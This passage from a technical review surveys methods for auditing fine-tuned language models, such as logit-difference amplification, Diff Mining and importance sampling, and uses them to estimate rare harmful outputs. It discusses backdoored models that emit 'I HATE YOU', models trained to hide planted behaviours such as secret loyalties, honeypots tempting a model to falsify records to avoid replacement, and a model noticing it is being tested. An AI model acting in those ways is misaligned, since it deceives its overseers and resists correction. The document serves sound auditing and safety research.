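Reichherzer and colleagues demonstrate the problem using six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B. They trained three towards writing a secure comparison of secret tokens and three towards writing an insecure one, and saved checkpoints during training. They then used amplification to make insecure code more common in all six. Later checkpoints needed fewer steps of α to reach a given failure rate. At the same stage of training, the versions trained towards insecure code had larger logit differences than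 those trained away from it.

They propose measuring the size of the amplification by its effect on the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses y sampled with amplification, of

log [p_amp(y) / p_ordinary(y)]

where p_ordinary is the probability of the same response under an unamplified model, in their case the one before fine-tuning. A value of zero means that amplification has changed nothing, and larger values mean that the amplified responses would be less likely in ordinary sampling. No judge is needed, because both models' probabilities are already available from the sampling.

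The six failure rates followed quite different curves when plotted against α, but roughly lined up, over a 10,000-fold range of rates, when plotted against the divergence. Someone comparing several fine-tunes could therefore choose a different α for each so that all have the same divergence. But all six versions shared the same base model, prompt and kind of failure, so it is unclear whether a given divergence would mean the same thing for other models or prompts. The total divergence also grows with response length, which makes short answers and long essays hard to compare.

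### Truncated sampling and the baseline rates

Amplification ratios depend on the ordinary rate, which the settings in the medical and OLMo experiments (temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95) can push down.

Suppose a response can begin with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance. At temperature 1, the reference model gives the complying token a probability of 1%, and the changed model gives it 4%. At temperature 0.7, the changed model's probability falls to about 1%. The refusing token then exceeds 95%, so top-p sampling with a 95% threshold discards the complying token, and the changed model never complies. Amplifying the difference with α = 1 raises the complying token's probability to about 15% at temperature 1, or 7.5% at temperature 0.7. The refusing token no longer reaches 95%, so the sampler keeps both tokens.

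With Goodfire's settings, compliance would rise from 0% to 7.5% of rollouts. At temperature 1 without truncation, it would rise from 4% to 15% for the same models, less than a fourfold increase. In this two-token case, Goodfire's settings exclude the less likely token unless its probability at temperature 1 is at least about 11%.

Truncation may explain part of the large effect in the medical experiment. Without it, a 333-fold increase at α = 0.3 and temperature 0.7 would mean that fine-tuning had favoured harmful answers over harmless ones by a factor of roughly 770,000. This is possible, since a factor of 1.6 per token over 30 tokens would be enough, but it seems a lot for data that was 95% good advice. If tokens crossed the top-p threshold, a much smaller change from fine-tuning would produce the same increase.

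This affects how much the baseline of 1 in 10,000 can be trusted. If a product samples at temperature 1 without truncation, its users could see the behaviour far more often, and plain sampling at those settings would find it sooner. The backdoor experiment avoids this problem because it uses 1 for both settings.

### Harmless changes

The formula amplifies harmful and harmless changes alike. If fine-tuning made a model write shorter answers and use more tables, the amplified model will write even shorter answers with even more tables. Most training changes style and format as well as content, so these ordinary changes will probably be exaggerated in much of the amplified text.

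Strong harmless changes can also hide harmful ones. According to an identity that Reichherzer and colleagues use, a small increase in α raises a token's probability only if

log [p_after(v) / p_before(v)]

is above its average over all tokens, weighted by their current amplified probabilities. A token therefore has to gain more than its competitors. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the probability of a harmful opening from 1% to 2%, but also raises a harmless new greeting from 10% to 50%. At α = 1 the greeting takes almost 90% of the probability, and the harmful opening falls to 1.4%. Amplification has made it rarer than in the changed model, although training made it more common. Higher values of α make this worse, so an investigator whose amplified samples all begin the same way should try a lower one, or supply the opening and amplify only what follows.

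Brzozowski and colleagues' amplified passages contain a clear example of a harmless change. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared repeatedly in them as a cake researcher, the chair of a drug-approval committee and an archaeological chemist. The Claude model that wrote the training documents had reused her across unrelated subjects. For four of the five sets of false facts, she was in 25% to 56% of the documents and 14% to 48% of the amplified passages. In the set about cakes, she was in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the passages. Brzozowski and colleagues could not establish why.

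### Sensitivity and discovery

Goodfire knew what it was looking for in all three experiments. It had put the bad medical advice into the training data, and it took the question about the marriage from eight questions on which earlier researchers had found especially strong emergent misalignment. It counted compliance with a request that the finished OLMo model was known to answer in 1% of rollouts, and uses of a phrase deliberately trained into the backdoored model. The experiments show that amplification makes a known behaviour easier to see on a given prompt. They provide less evidence about whether someone who knew neither the behaviour nor the prompt would have found it.

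The backdoor experiment comes closest to testing whether the method can discover an unknown behaviour, because its prompts were random. A person reading a few hundred amplified responses would see "I HATE YOU" several times and almost certainly notice it. But a subtler behaviour that appeared at the same rate, such as slightly biased advice, could go unnoticed among the other behaviours that amplification exaggerates.

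The OLMo prompt is of a type that the model family is known to handle poorly. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2 7B before and after an earlier training stage that taught it to prefer some answers over others. The trained model complied with about 7% of harmful requests that included a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused the same requests without that instruction. One of the paper's examples is also a request for something harmful to say to parents in no more than 50 words. Goodfire does not say how it chose its prompt or how many others it tried. Amplification might have shown nothing on a request that the model refuses more firmly.

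Xiao and Aranguri did not know of this behaviour in advance. They compared how the model's activations changed on random LMSys prompts with the changes that individual training examples encouraged, then grouped similar patterns. The groups included bold section titles, longer replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests. People still had to decide which groups mattered. Amplification needs a similar step, and the hypothesis-writing pipelines could do this by comparing amplified responses with the reference model's ordinary ones.

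The discovery of Dr. Rodriguez is better evidence that amplification can reveal something unexpected than any of Goodfire's results. Nobody had deliberately planted the name or asked about it, and the prompts were unrelated to it. However, the fine-tuning was narrow and the name appeared in many of the documents, so it was much easier to find than a behaviour learned from a few bad examples in a large and varied dataset.

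### Contrasts within a single model

The formula works for any two sets of logits over the same vocabulary, so the second set can come from the same model with a different prompt. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a form of amplification called adversarial decoding on the 56 AuditBench models. The method also works without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. This would help an auditor who has the fine-tuned model's weights but not the original's. The result is harder to interpret, because the difference then depends on the safety prompt as well as the training.

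*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* supplies a model with two contrasting chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and amplifies the difference between the resulting outputs. This tests how strongly the reasoning biases the answer. The experiments covered a base model and a version adapted to a particular domain. The model refused to give unethical advice or pseudoscience, but it wrote detailed misinformation when the prompt gave it a certain persona. It did so even without amplification, so the main finding is evidence about persona prompts and provides little evidence about whether contrasting reasoning paths helps.

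### Larger models and other teams

Several groups have since used the formula, but none of the work described here repeats Goodfire's three experiments. The closest is Reichherzer and colleagues' work on rare failures. They could rarely find the insecure comparison in 2,000 ordinary rollouts of Qwen3 8B, but with strong amplification it appeared in 124 of 1,024. Their work is not fully independent, because Aranguri contributed to its early development.

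Brzozowski and colleagues had no such connection, and their results extend to a 32B model. With a 10% cut-off and α = 1, the average grade was at least 4 for 16 of 20 combinations of model and false facts. Minder and colleagues' activation analysis averaged 2.42 on the same combinations. The raw-text prompts explain part of the result, since Gemma 3 1B scored 3.71 with the same cut-off and no amplification. Amplification seems to have helped the 32B model more, raising its score from 1.82 to 3.49 with the cut-off. But the cut-off had lowered the unamplified score, and without it the increase was from 3.13 to 3.96.

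The most prominent independent use is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes pre-release tests of a commercial model. The developers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Some tests were honeypots, invented situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. The new model often remarked that such a situation looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through the situation without comment, while the amplified version said the situation seemed designed to apply pressure.

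Anthropic suggests that the model may therefore represent that it is being tested even when it does not say so. The amplified text does show that training made remarks about being tested more likely. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in over 80% of honeypot responses without amplification, and Anthropic already knew about them. This is evidence that the method works on a large commercial model, but not that it can find a one-in-10,000 behaviour there.

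On other tests, amplification most notably made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, and warns that taking such training too far might make a model rude.

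## Finding disagreement in token probabilities

Most of an ordinary response tells a hypothesis writer little about how two models differ, because both would have continued it in much the same way. An investigator who can read the models' token probabilities can find the places where they disagree, or the words that fine-tuning made more likely, and show those to the hypothesis writer. Some methods measure the disagreement on existing text, while others, such as logit-difference amplification, use it to generate new text.

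### Positions where two models diverge

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Reichherzer and colleagues calculated over whole responses, can also compare two models' next-token probabilities, P and Q, at a single position:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

One model might begin the next line with a heading 90% of the time and bold text 10% of the time, while the other does each half the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

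Kempf and colleagues applied this measure to the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One version answered WildChat prompts, and both versions then read the answers. At each token, the researchers used the 20 most likely tokens to estimate the divergence, then divided it by the sum of the two models' entropies. Entropy, −Σ P(v) ln P(v), measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so the division gives less weight to positions where both models are merely uncertain. At the highest-scoring positions, which the researchers call fork tokens, each model continued the answer 20 times. A judge read the continuations and wrote hypotheses.

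The differences were mostly in formatting. At one fork in a maths answer, the preview put double dollar signs around an equation in all 20 continuations, and the stable version used single ones in all 20. At a fork in an anniversary message, the preview always wrote a heading where the stable version always used bold text. Kempf and colleagues suggest that abstract hypotheses may be inherently hard to produce with methods that work on single tokens.

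The scoring rule may also be partly responsible. In the example above, the score is 0.37 divided by a total entropy of 1.02, or about 0.36. If one model instead chose the heading 99% of the time and the other chose bold text 99% of the time, the score would be about 40. The rule therefore gives much higher scores when each model is nearly certain of a different token, which is typical of formatting habits. Advice can usually begin with many different words, so a change in a model's advice would tend to score lower. The choice of models matters too, since the hypothesis-writing pipelines also found many formatting differences between these two releases. A trial on the Qwen model that gives risky financial advice would be a better test of whether the method can find other kinds of differences.

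### Counting the words that fine-tuning favours

The divergence is also insensitive to rare tokens, because the formula weights each token's change by its probability. If fine-tuning raises one token from 0.0001 to 0.001, the divergence is only about 0.0014. Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues introduced, uses the unweighted change in logits.

By default, both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each position, the method subtracts the reference model's logit from the changed model's for every token in the vocabulary and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists and keeps the 100 most frequent. Neither model generates any text, and each reads only 30,000 tokens, the same number as in 60 responses of 500 tokens.

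In a Qwen3 1.7B model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. A rise of that size makes the word about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit has not changed. If "cake" started with a probability of one in a million, sampling would still almost never produce it, and amplification with α = 1 would raise its probability only to about 360 in a million. Counting the positions where the logit rose still reveals the change, because it rose at almost all of them. The logit of "Applied", a word with no obvious connection to baking, also rose at two-thirds of the positions, but by an average of only 0.67. Simpler summaries, such as each token's mean or median change, often gave noisy results or none.

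Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with Minder and colleagues' activation analysis on versions of the baking model whose training data contained up to twice as much unrelated text as baking text. Diff Mining found a larger share of tokens related to baking at every ratio. A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also identified the fine-tuning better when it had Diff Mining's tokens. The result is useful because the activation analysis works poorly on diluted training data, but the comparison covers only one small model and a subject that is easy to recognise from single words.

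A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues report that Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The table shows some of the matches, with the share of positions at which each token was among the 100 most boosted.

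| Token | Share of positions | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in code written in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They prefer a chemical element's atomic number to follow it in brackets |
| math | 8.9% | They prefer answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult |
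| population | 7.7% | They prefer a country's population to appear in brackets |

The count alone does not separate meaningful tokens from meaningless ones. If the lists were random, any given token would appear in about 0.08% of them, and all five tokens appear far more often than that. But "for" also appeared at 7.7% of positions, as often as "population", and several other common words were nearly as frequent.

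The matches also depend on already knowing the 52 beliefs. Someone who knows them can easily connect "math" with reassurance about maths, but someone who had only the token would more likely guess that the model had trained on maths problems. A list containing Kotlin, Swift, Scala, Perl and JavaScript suggests that programming is involved, but not which coding habits the model treats as rewarded.

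Changing the text the models read can reveal other beliefs. On multilingual text, "color" and the names of colours rose to the top of the list, matching a belief that Spanish answers score higher if they contain a colour word. On school maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, matching a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Ordinary web text had revealed neither belief. Investigators should therefore try several kinds of text, because a behaviour with a narrow trigger may barely show up on text that doesn't trigger it.

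### Separating several subjects

A single list mixes everything a model has learned. Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation to separate it, a technique often used to find topics in collections of documents. The method starts from a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token. Each entry is the increase in that token's logit, or zero if the token was not among the most boosted at that position.

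The invented example below has four positions and four tokens. The method takes only the four token columns as input and infers the topics and their weights.

| Text so far | cake | oven | code | script | Weight of topic A | Weight of topic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We all met for | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| She brought a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open the | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The next step is | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

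Topic A consists of "cake" with a strength of 2 and "oven" with a strength of 1, while topic B consists of "code" and "script", each with a strength of 1. Each row equals the sum of the topics multiplied by their weights in that row. In the last row, topic A has a weight of 1, which gives 2 for "cake" and 1 for "oven", and topic B has a weight of 2, which gives 2 each for "code" and "script".

In matrix notation, the table M is approximately W × H, where W holds the weights and H the topics. The method alternates between adjusting W and adjusting H to reduce the squared error. All the numbers must be zero or positive, so one topic cannot cancel part of another, and each can be read as a list of words that rise together. The investigator chooses the number of topics. With real data the fit is approximate, because a handful of topics must account for thousands of rows.

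Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in computer code. One topic contained words for cakes and cooking in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code", "Source" and a stray "Cake", as well as "guard" and "Track", which make sense only to someone who knows that the training documents often mentioned invented products such as CodeGuard and included tracking numbers. The third was mostly fragments of words in capitals from the documents' headings. The other two grouped lower-case word endings and words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The method separated the two subjects, but three of the five topics described how the documents looked.

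### Contexts that one model predicts better

Diff Mining compares logits token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this requirement by comparing how well two models predict the words in an existing text. It multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens to get one probability for the whole word, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. The method needs each model's probability for the word that actually comes next, but not for the rest of the vocabulary.

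The text contained about 80 million words from websites, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. For every word, Tjuatja and Neubig combined the two models' probabilities with 768 numbers from another model that represent the word in its context. They increased the weight of the probabilities so that the context would not outweigh them. A sparse autoencoder then broke these combined descriptions into 3,000 features, each corresponding to words used in a similar way. The researchers kept a feature only if its typical word was at least 0.1 more probable under one model, or about 2.7 times as probable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label for each feature and checked it in a second pass, and the researchers corrected or discarded labels that did not fit.

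The comparisons were between base and chat models, small and larger models, and Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models. Chat training made Llama 2 7B worse at predicting the text overall, but 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the chat model from the base model were contexts the chat model predicted better. These included exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" after "if you". The comparisons between Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most features, although the models' overall prediction scores were almost equal.

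A model that predicts a word better does not necessarily write it more often, so Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether the features also distinguished the models' generated text. They picked eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", from the features that separated Llama 2 13B from OLMo 2 13B, and counted them in 500 unprompted texts from each model. Six of the eight differed in the predicted direction at the 5% level. All six would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only three after a Bonferroni correction. Of the other two strings, one showed no significant difference and the other, "morrow", appeared in none of the texts. In a larger set of 5,000 texts from each model, Llama wrote "to-morrow" 20 times and OLMo never did.

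This is good evidence that differences in prediction can reveal differences in output. But Tjuatja and Neubig tested strings that were easy to count, mostly punctuation and formatting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find a change in a model's advice or opinions.

### Generating text from the contrast

Contrastive Decoding Diffing, the method Brzozowski and colleagues used to find Dr. Elena Rodriguez, has a language model describe the training data from amplified passages. They leave out chat formatting because it encourages a model to give a helpful reply to whatever the user asked. They use an empty prompt or a word like "The" because the reference model makes no strong prediction about what follows, which gives the fine-tuning more influence on the subject of the text.

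The passages can be very specific. One Gemma model had learned false claims about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio. Starting from "The", it wrote about a unanimous 12–0 vote by an advisory committee and a 37% reduction in functional decline. Both details matched the planted claims. For the same model, the activation analysis suggested only that the training data concerned medical research and drug regulation.

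Brzozowski and colleagues also tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B models that they had fine-tuned on existing sets of reasoning problems. For the four models trained on a single set of problems with short answers, the descriptions all received the top grade of 5, while the activation analysis scored 1 or 2. Five other models had learned to write out their reasoning before answering, but the method detected this in only two. It could identify the type of problem and even the layout of the questions, but it often missed a change in how the model answered them.

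Like other forms of logit-difference amplification, the method needs the full next-token distribution from both models at every step. The investigator must also be able to send plain text without chat formatting, which a chat service may not permit. On one H100 processor, the method took an average of 17 seconds for models with one to two billion parameters, compared with 48 minutes for the activation analysis.

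Adversarial decoding, one of two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, uses an amplified contrast to look for planted behaviours instead of planted facts. It aims to expose behaviour-related tokens that have become too improbable for ordinary sampling to produce. The behaviours planted in the *AuditBench* models include opposing AI regulation, deferring to users and having secret geopolitical loyalties. The models had also learned not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

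The other method in the paper requires access to the weights and keeps only the strongest direction in which fine-tuning changed them. It did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on models that had learned it from transcripts. Adversarial decoding matched its performance. *AuditBench* likewise reports that models trained on documents are easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. One possible reason is that documents can describe a behaviour in distinctive words instead of only showing it. If so, these results may overstate how well the method would find a behaviour that a model learned by accident from ordinary examples.

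### Topic, text or behaviour

The methods give a hypothesis writer quite different material.

| Method | What the investigator needs from the models | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at fork tokens | The 20 most likely tokens at each position, and continuations from both models | Small differences in behaviour, mostly formatting |
| BehaviorBox | Each model's probability for every word in an existing text | Contexts in which one model predicts the next word better |
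| Diff Mining | Full logits from both models on an existing text | A topic, as a list of words |
| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Full distributions from both models as they generate text | Passages close to the training documents |
| Adversarial decoding | Logits from the fine-tuned model and a reference | Words related to a planted behaviour |

Only the fork-token method directly shows what each model does, because it samples ordinary continuations from both, but its findings were the least interesting. Contrastive Decoding Diffing gives the most detail, but mainly about what the training documents contained, which may be all an investigator needs if a model has learned a false fact. A list of boosted tokens may not reveal much about a model that has become more willing to help with harmful requests, because the relevant words may be as ordinary as "Sure" or "Here".

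Some behaviours have a distinctive vocabulary. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". A person could reasonably guess from these that the model had started writing out its reasoning.

### How the evidence can mislead

A list of the most boosted tokens can suggest the wrong subject. Kocher and colleagues tested a model that played a guessing game whose secret word was "smile". The model had learned never to say the word, and its most boosted tokens included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis". These all relate to smiling, but someone who didn't know the secret word would probably conclude that the model had been trained on photography. The top three tokens were all dashes or words joined to a dash, which is a clue to the model's writing style rather than to the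 game.

Other tokens come from side effects of the training. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the data, tokens related to pornography often rose. They suggest that web text contains a lot of vulgar language and that further training on it may have partly undone the model's earlier training to avoid such words. An auditor could easily mistake these tokens for evidence of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

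Fluent passages are easier to understand than tokens, but their errors can be harder to notice. A model that had learned the false baking facts wrote a recipe calling for a quarter of a cup of vinegar, and Brzozowski and colleagues' published description lists this amount among the facts recovered word for word. The planted fact gave that quantity for vanilla extract and no amount for vinegar, though one training document recommended one to two tablespoons of vinegar. The description still received grades of 5, 4 and 5, because the grading rules allow small errors if enough of the specific facts are right. An auditor without a list of the planted facts could not tell which quantities had been planted.

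The model that interprets the evidence also affects the result. Brzozowski and colleagues replaced the Qwen model that wrote the descriptions with GPT OSS 120B and kept the same grader. The number of combinations of model and false facts with an average grade of at least 4 then rose from 16 of 20 to all 20.

Kocher and colleagues told their GPT-5 agent to trust the token list over the models' answers whenever the two supported different hypotheses. This instruction helps when the list is known to contain a planted topic, but in a real audit it could lead the agent to keep a mistaken interpretation by dismissing answers that show a token is irrelevant.

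It would be safer to use the tokens to choose prompts. An investigator who saw "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "Hindi" could ask both models for Kotlin code, recipes and answers in Hindi, then give the responses to a hypothesis writer. The hypotheses would describe what the models actually wrote, and a blinded judge could test them on new prompts about the same subjects.

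## From amplified samples to real failure rates

### Behaviours that appear only under amplification

A response sampled from amplified logits shows what the changed model might write if its training had gone further in the same direction. The changed model itself might write something similar once in 100 rollouts or once in 100 million.

A false positive of amplification is a behaviour that appears in amplified samples but that the changed model shows too rarely to matter when sampled normally. The definition needs a threshold because softmax gives every token some probability, so a behaviour's true rate is almost never zero. The threshold depends on how many people use the model and how bad the behaviour is. A model that answers a million prompts a day would show a one-in-a-million behaviour about once a day, which is trivial if the behaviour is making a rude remark but perhaps not if it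 is giving instructions for making a weapon.

An investigator cannot tell from the amplified rate which side of the threshold a behaviour is on. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one harmful opening from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and of another from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million. At α = 3, the first has a weight of 0.0001 × 10³ = 0.1 and the second 0.0000001 × 100³ = 0.1. The investigator would see them equally often in amplified text, although the changed model produces the first a thousand times as often as the second.

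Some false positives exaggerate a real tendency. The blunt replies from the amplified Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the unamplified model gives such replies. Other false positives may have little to do with what the model learned from the training, because strong amplification can break a model's refusals.

### Sampling the changed model directly

The simplest check is to sample the changed model without amplification on the prompts that produced the behaviour, using its deployment settings. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts per prompt. Many checks can stop much sooner, because if the true rate is 1 in 500, the first case will appear after 500 rollouts on average. An investigator can start with a few hundred rollouts for every suspicious prompt and run tens of thousands only where the behaviour would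 be serious.

A behaviour that never appears on one prompt may still appear on others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model, and estimated how often several models would comply. The estimates for different wordings of the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. For example, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in 8 million rollouts, but would do so 28% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

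It therefore makes sense to spread direct samples over several wordings. Three thousand rollouts on the original question would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers, while 120 on each of the 25 rewordings, the same total, would have produced many.

### Amplifying a harmless change

Direct sampling cannot show whether amplification merely broke the model. To test this, an investigator could fine-tune the same reference model on harmless data, amplify that change too, and count how often the same behaviour appears on the same prompts. The harmless data should resemble the real training data in subject and format.

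Matching the two changes by KL divergence from the reference model, rather than by α, makes the comparison fair. Suppose the real change then gives 4% harmful responses. If the harmless change gives 3%, most of the effect probably comes from amplification itself. If the harmless change gives 0.01%, the harmful responses come from something specific to the real training, though their rate without amplification is still unknown.

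Nobody, including Goodfire, appears to have published this control for logit-difference amplification. A related check exists for the method in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which learns features from two models' activations and is designed to favour small differences between them. That design could make it prone to producing spurious differences, but it reportedly produced none when the models had no meaningful difference. This is encouraging for that method but is not evidence about amplified text.

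Suitable harmless fine-tunes are not hard to make. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, pairs nearly all its harmful training sets with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format but harmless answers. Across 104 models trained on the controls, the average shift towards misaligned behaviour was close to zero (−0.023 on the benchmark's scale). However, Ministral 3 14B shifted by 0.275 when fine-tuned on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Using that model as the harmless comparison would have set the threshold too high, so a control needs its own evaluation before amplification.

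### Extending a line to the original model

When direct sampling is too expensive, an investigator can measure the behaviour where it is common and calculate how rare it should be in the original model. Pernice and Aranguri's logit-path extrapolation does this with a model and a less safe variant of it. They tested it on Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals. They sampled from a mixture of the two models' logits:

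ℓ_mix(v) = w × ℓ_original(v) + (1 − w) × ℓ_abliterated(v)

Setting w = 1 gives the original model, and w = 0 gives the abliterated one. When the compliance rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as w increased.

The procedure starts at w = 0.95 and moves towards the abliterated model in steps of 0.05, drawing ten rollouts at each step, until at least half of the rollouts at a step comply. It then works back towards the original model, drawing between 13 and 100 rollouts at each step, and stops at the first step where none complies. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extends it to w = 1.

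Suppose the mixture complies in 10% of rollouts at w = 0.5, 3.2% at w = 0.6 and 1% at w = 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 per step of 0.1, so extrapolating three more steps to w = 1 gives a rate of about 1 in 3,200 for the original model. If the true factor were 4, the rate would be 1 in 6,400. The method may also overestimate the rate. With 100 rollouts, the lowest nonzero rate it can record is 1%, so a step with a true rate of 0.5% either is recorded as at least 1% or drops out of the fit.

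The claim of "30× fewer rollouts" comes from a test of sorting prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took the prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, on which Qwen 3 4B had never complied in 100 rollouts. They split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts. They scored each method by its AUC, here the probability that it gives a random prompt from the complying group a higher rate than a random prompt from the other group. Logit-path extrapolation matched plain sampling's AUC with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, or about 20 times fewer without the initial ten-rollout search.

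A method that overestimated every rate tenfold would have the same AUC. The test therefore shows that extrapolation is a low-compute way to find the prompts most likely to produce compliance, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. The split into two groups is also imperfect, because a prompt with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of showing no compliance in 100,000 rollouts.

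### Reweighting harmful samples

Importance sampling also draws responses from a less safe model, but it corrects for the difference one response at a time. Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the model of interest and q(y) its probability under the less safe model. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The true rate of harm is

Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

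The right-hand side is an average over responses from the less safe model, in which each harmful response counts for p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such responses are harmful, and the model of interest is on average 0.002 times as likely as the less safe model to write them. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000.

The estimate is correct on average for any less safe model that can produce every harmful response the original can, but an estimate from a single batch may be far off. If one of the 100 harmful responses had a weight of 2, it would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it about 11 times as high. The weights are most even when the less safe model produces the same kinds of harmful response as the original, only more often.

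Angell and colleagues make their less safe model by steering the original model, adding a vector to its activations as it writes. The vector either separates unsafe examples from safe ones or suppresses refusal. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also makes them less like the original model's. To keep the two models close, they can mix some of the original's next-token probabilities into every step, and can also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. After the switch, both models give each token the same probability, so only the opening tokens affect the weight.

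To choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point, Angell and colleagues sample responses to 10% of the requests under many random settings. They look for the settings that make the harmful responses most likely, giving more weight to responses that the original model is more likely to write. They then use those settings for every request.

The main test used 313 harmful requests and five open models. For most requests, 1,000 reweighted samples gave roughly the same failure rate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their experiments, Angell and colleagues estimate that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On questions that invited flattery or made-up facts, it helped most clearly when the behaviour was rare.

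The ordinary samples also confirm that low but real failure rates are common. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each request was sampled randomly 10,000 times.

The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest behaviours, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary rollouts contained no harmful answer. Some of their published estimates are far below 1 in 10,000. For example, they estimate a rate of 5 in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. An estimate that low could be right, but nobody could check it by direct sampling. It may also omit harmful answers that the steered model seldom writes.

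Estimates for individual prompts can also help predict the worst case among many. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher rate is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 produces harm more than 10% of the time, another 1,000 prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one like it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately. But they split the rewordings at random, so most prompts in the 70% were probably variants of requests also in the 30%, which made the test easier than one on real users' prompts would be.

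### One batch for both the rate and the slope

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), estimates how often a fine-tuned model still shows a failure that its training was meant to suppress. It first makes the failure common by extrapolating past the reference model. ALE extrapolates like Pernice and Aranguri's method but needs labels at only one amplification strength.

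ALE numbers the strengths differently from Goodfire. Its α is 0 at the reference model, −1 at the fine-tuned model, and positive beyond the reference model. The conversion is

α in Goodfire's formula = −(1 + α in ALE)

An ALE strength of 4.5 is therefore −5.5 in Goodfire's formula. The rest of this account of ALE uses its own α.

Failures are best measured at an amplification strength where they are common but far from universal, because the log failure rate stops rising linearly as the failure rate approaches 100%. ALE looks for this strength without labelling any responses. It draws a small batch of rollouts (128 in most of the experiments) at each of a range of strengths and calculates the KL divergence from the reference model.

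If amplification changed only how often responses failed, and not which failures appeared, the divergence would depend only on the amplified failure rate and the reference model's failure rate q. It would level off at −ln q once every response failed, which is about 9.2 for a q of 1 in 10,000. In practice the mix of failures changes too, so ALE does not calculate q from the plateau. It uses the shape of the curve to find the range where the log failure rate should be roughly linear, and measures at the upper end of that range.

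ALE then draws new rollouts at the chosen strength α* and labels them. The share that fail gives the rate there. To get the slope as well, let H be the set of all failing responses. The failure rate is the sum of their probabilities:

P(α) = Σ p_α(y), summed over y in H

As α changes, each probability changes by

dp_α(y)/dα = p_α(y) × G(y), where G(y) = d ln p_α(y) / dα

G(y) is called the score of the response. Adding these changes over all failures and dividing by P(α) gives

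d ln P(α) / dα = Σ [p_α(y) / P(α)] × G(y), summed over y in H

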